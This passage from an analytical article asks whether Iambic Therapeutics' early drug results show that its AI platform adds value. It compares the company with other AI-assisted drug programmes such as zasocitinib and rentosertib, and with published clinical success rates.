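If IAM217 and IAM-C1 are timed from their estimated patent filings, the three programmes had already averaged more than three years by December 2026. That is well below six years, but it is a minimum, because work on IAM217 and IAM-C1 began before the filings and neither one is known to have reached a patient.

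Comparing a company's fastest project with an industry average also favours the company. If one conventional programme in 20 reached Phase 1 within two years, a company with three such programmes would have a 14% chance of at least one doing so without any help from AI. A fairer comparison would cover every programme Iambic has started, including any it abandoned.

### Do the early results validate the platform?

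Miller said in 2025 that the first patient results showed Iambic's platform could turn model predictions into "meaningful clinical impact". The company argues that building physics into its models lets them explore unfamiliar chemistry. The binding mode of IAM1363 gives this some support, because it is the first reported type II inhibitor of HER2, a target many companies have worked on for decades. A small company found it quickly, and it has shrunk tumours in people who had already taken other HER2 drugs. Iambic goes further in its filings, suggesting that its approach could "disrupt legacy drug discovery paradigms", Wu reported.

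The results show that Iambic can produce an active drug, but not how much AI contributed, because nobody knows what the same chemists would have made without it.

Other teams have reached similar goals. Proteopedia, an online encyclopedia of molecular structures, describes an oral drug that bonds to normal HER2 and to the exon 20 mutant YVMA while avoiding normal EGFR. Boehringer Ingelheim's zongertinib does much the same. *Preclinical and clinical activity of DZD1516* (Zhang, McAndrew and colleagues, 2023) reported on Dizal's brain-penetrant drug five months before Iambic filed its IND. None of these teams is known for using AI to design its drug, although most drug companies now use some computer modelling.

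A single success against a proven target is weak evidence that AI improves drug design. Suppose a drug against such a target has a 70% chance of shrinking some tumours if chemists design it in the usual way, and an 85% chance if AI helps. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AI helps should raise that estimate to only 55% after seeing tumours shrink. The same result would be stronger evidence for a new target, where conventional drugs usually fail.

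nexi.fund argues that milestone payments from Iambic's partners would be the only outside proof that AI-designed molecules are worth paying for. Such payments would show that a partner's programme was advancing, and they would come from companies with their own chemists to judge the molecules. But drug companies also pay milestones for conventional discoveries, so the payments would leave the same question open.

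Iambic could better measure how much its models contribute by running an experiment in its own weekly rounds. If it made 30 compounds a week, the models could choose 15 and chemists working without them could choose the other 15. After 20 weeks, each group would have chosen 300 compounds. If 36 of the models' choices met all the requirements and only 18 of the chemists' did, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 100 experiments. Assigning problems at random would matter, because chemists might otherwise give the models the easier ones. Both groups would use the same equipment, so the experiment would also separate the models' effect from that of the robots.

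### How other AI-designed drugs have performed

Results from other companies are mixed. AI contributed much more to some of the drugs in the table than to others, and some relied more on physics simulations than on machine learning.

| Drug and developer | Role of AI or simulation | Result in people |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, Takeda (discovered by Nimbus and Schrödinger) | Ranked possible molecules against a known target, TYK2 | Succeeded in two Phase 3 psoriasis trials; more than half of patients had at least 90% improvement by week 16 |
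| Rentosertib, Insilico | Proposed the target and designed the molecule | In a 71-patient Phase 2a trial, lung capacity rose by 98 mL at the top dose and fell by 20 mL with placebo |
| Zovegalisib, Relay | Showed how mutations change a known target | With a hormone therapy, shrank tumours in about 39% of patients with measurable breast cancer |
| REC-617, Recursion (from Exscientia) | Helped design a drug against a known target, CDK7 | One partial response in the first report, on fewer than 20 patients |
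| REC-994, Recursion | Found a new use for an existing compound | Recursion stopped development in 2025 after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Helped choose the target | No better than placebo at relieving eczema in Phase 2a |

Zasocitinib is the strongest case, because it has worked in large randomized trials. As with IAM1363, the developers chose a target that other companies had already studied and used computation to find a more selective molecule. Its success therefore supports Iambic's general strategy more than the idea that AI can find new biology.

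Rentosertib is a better test of that idea because AI also proposed its target. The early result is promising, but only 18 patients took the top dose, and the margins of error for that group and the placebo group overlap. Insilico needs a larger trial to show that the drug protects the lungs.

Among the cancer drugs, zovegalisib has a higher response rate than IAM1363, but the patients received it with a hormone therapy and all had the same type of cancer. REC-617 had weaker early results than IAM1363. Neither comparison provides much information about the software used to develop the drugs.

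The speed of a drug's design is a poor guide to its success. In January 2020, Exscientia and its Japanese partner, Sumitomo Dainippon, announced that DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had taken less than 12 months to design, compared with the typical four and a half years. Sumitomo dropped the drug after Phase 1.

The best-known study of success rates, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) by Jayatunga and colleagues, covers trials up to the end of 2023, so it doesn't include most of the results in the table.

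| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Exact 95% interval | Usual rate for cancer drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68–97% | About 50% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% | About 25% |

The Phase 1 rate is high, and chance is unlikely to explain all of it. AI may help chemists avoid molecules that are toxic or that the body handles badly. But the count includes drugs for many diseases, repurposed compounds that people had already taken, and drugs against familiar targets, all of which could raise the rate. Young companies have few other drugs, so they may also push a mediocre one into Phase 2 when a large company would stop.

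The Phase 2 figure matters more for Iambic's next step with IAM1363, but it is much less certain. It is based on only ten drugs, so the true rate could be well below or far above the usual one. None of Iambic's three candidates counts toward either figure yet, since IAM1363 is still in its Phase 1/1b trial.
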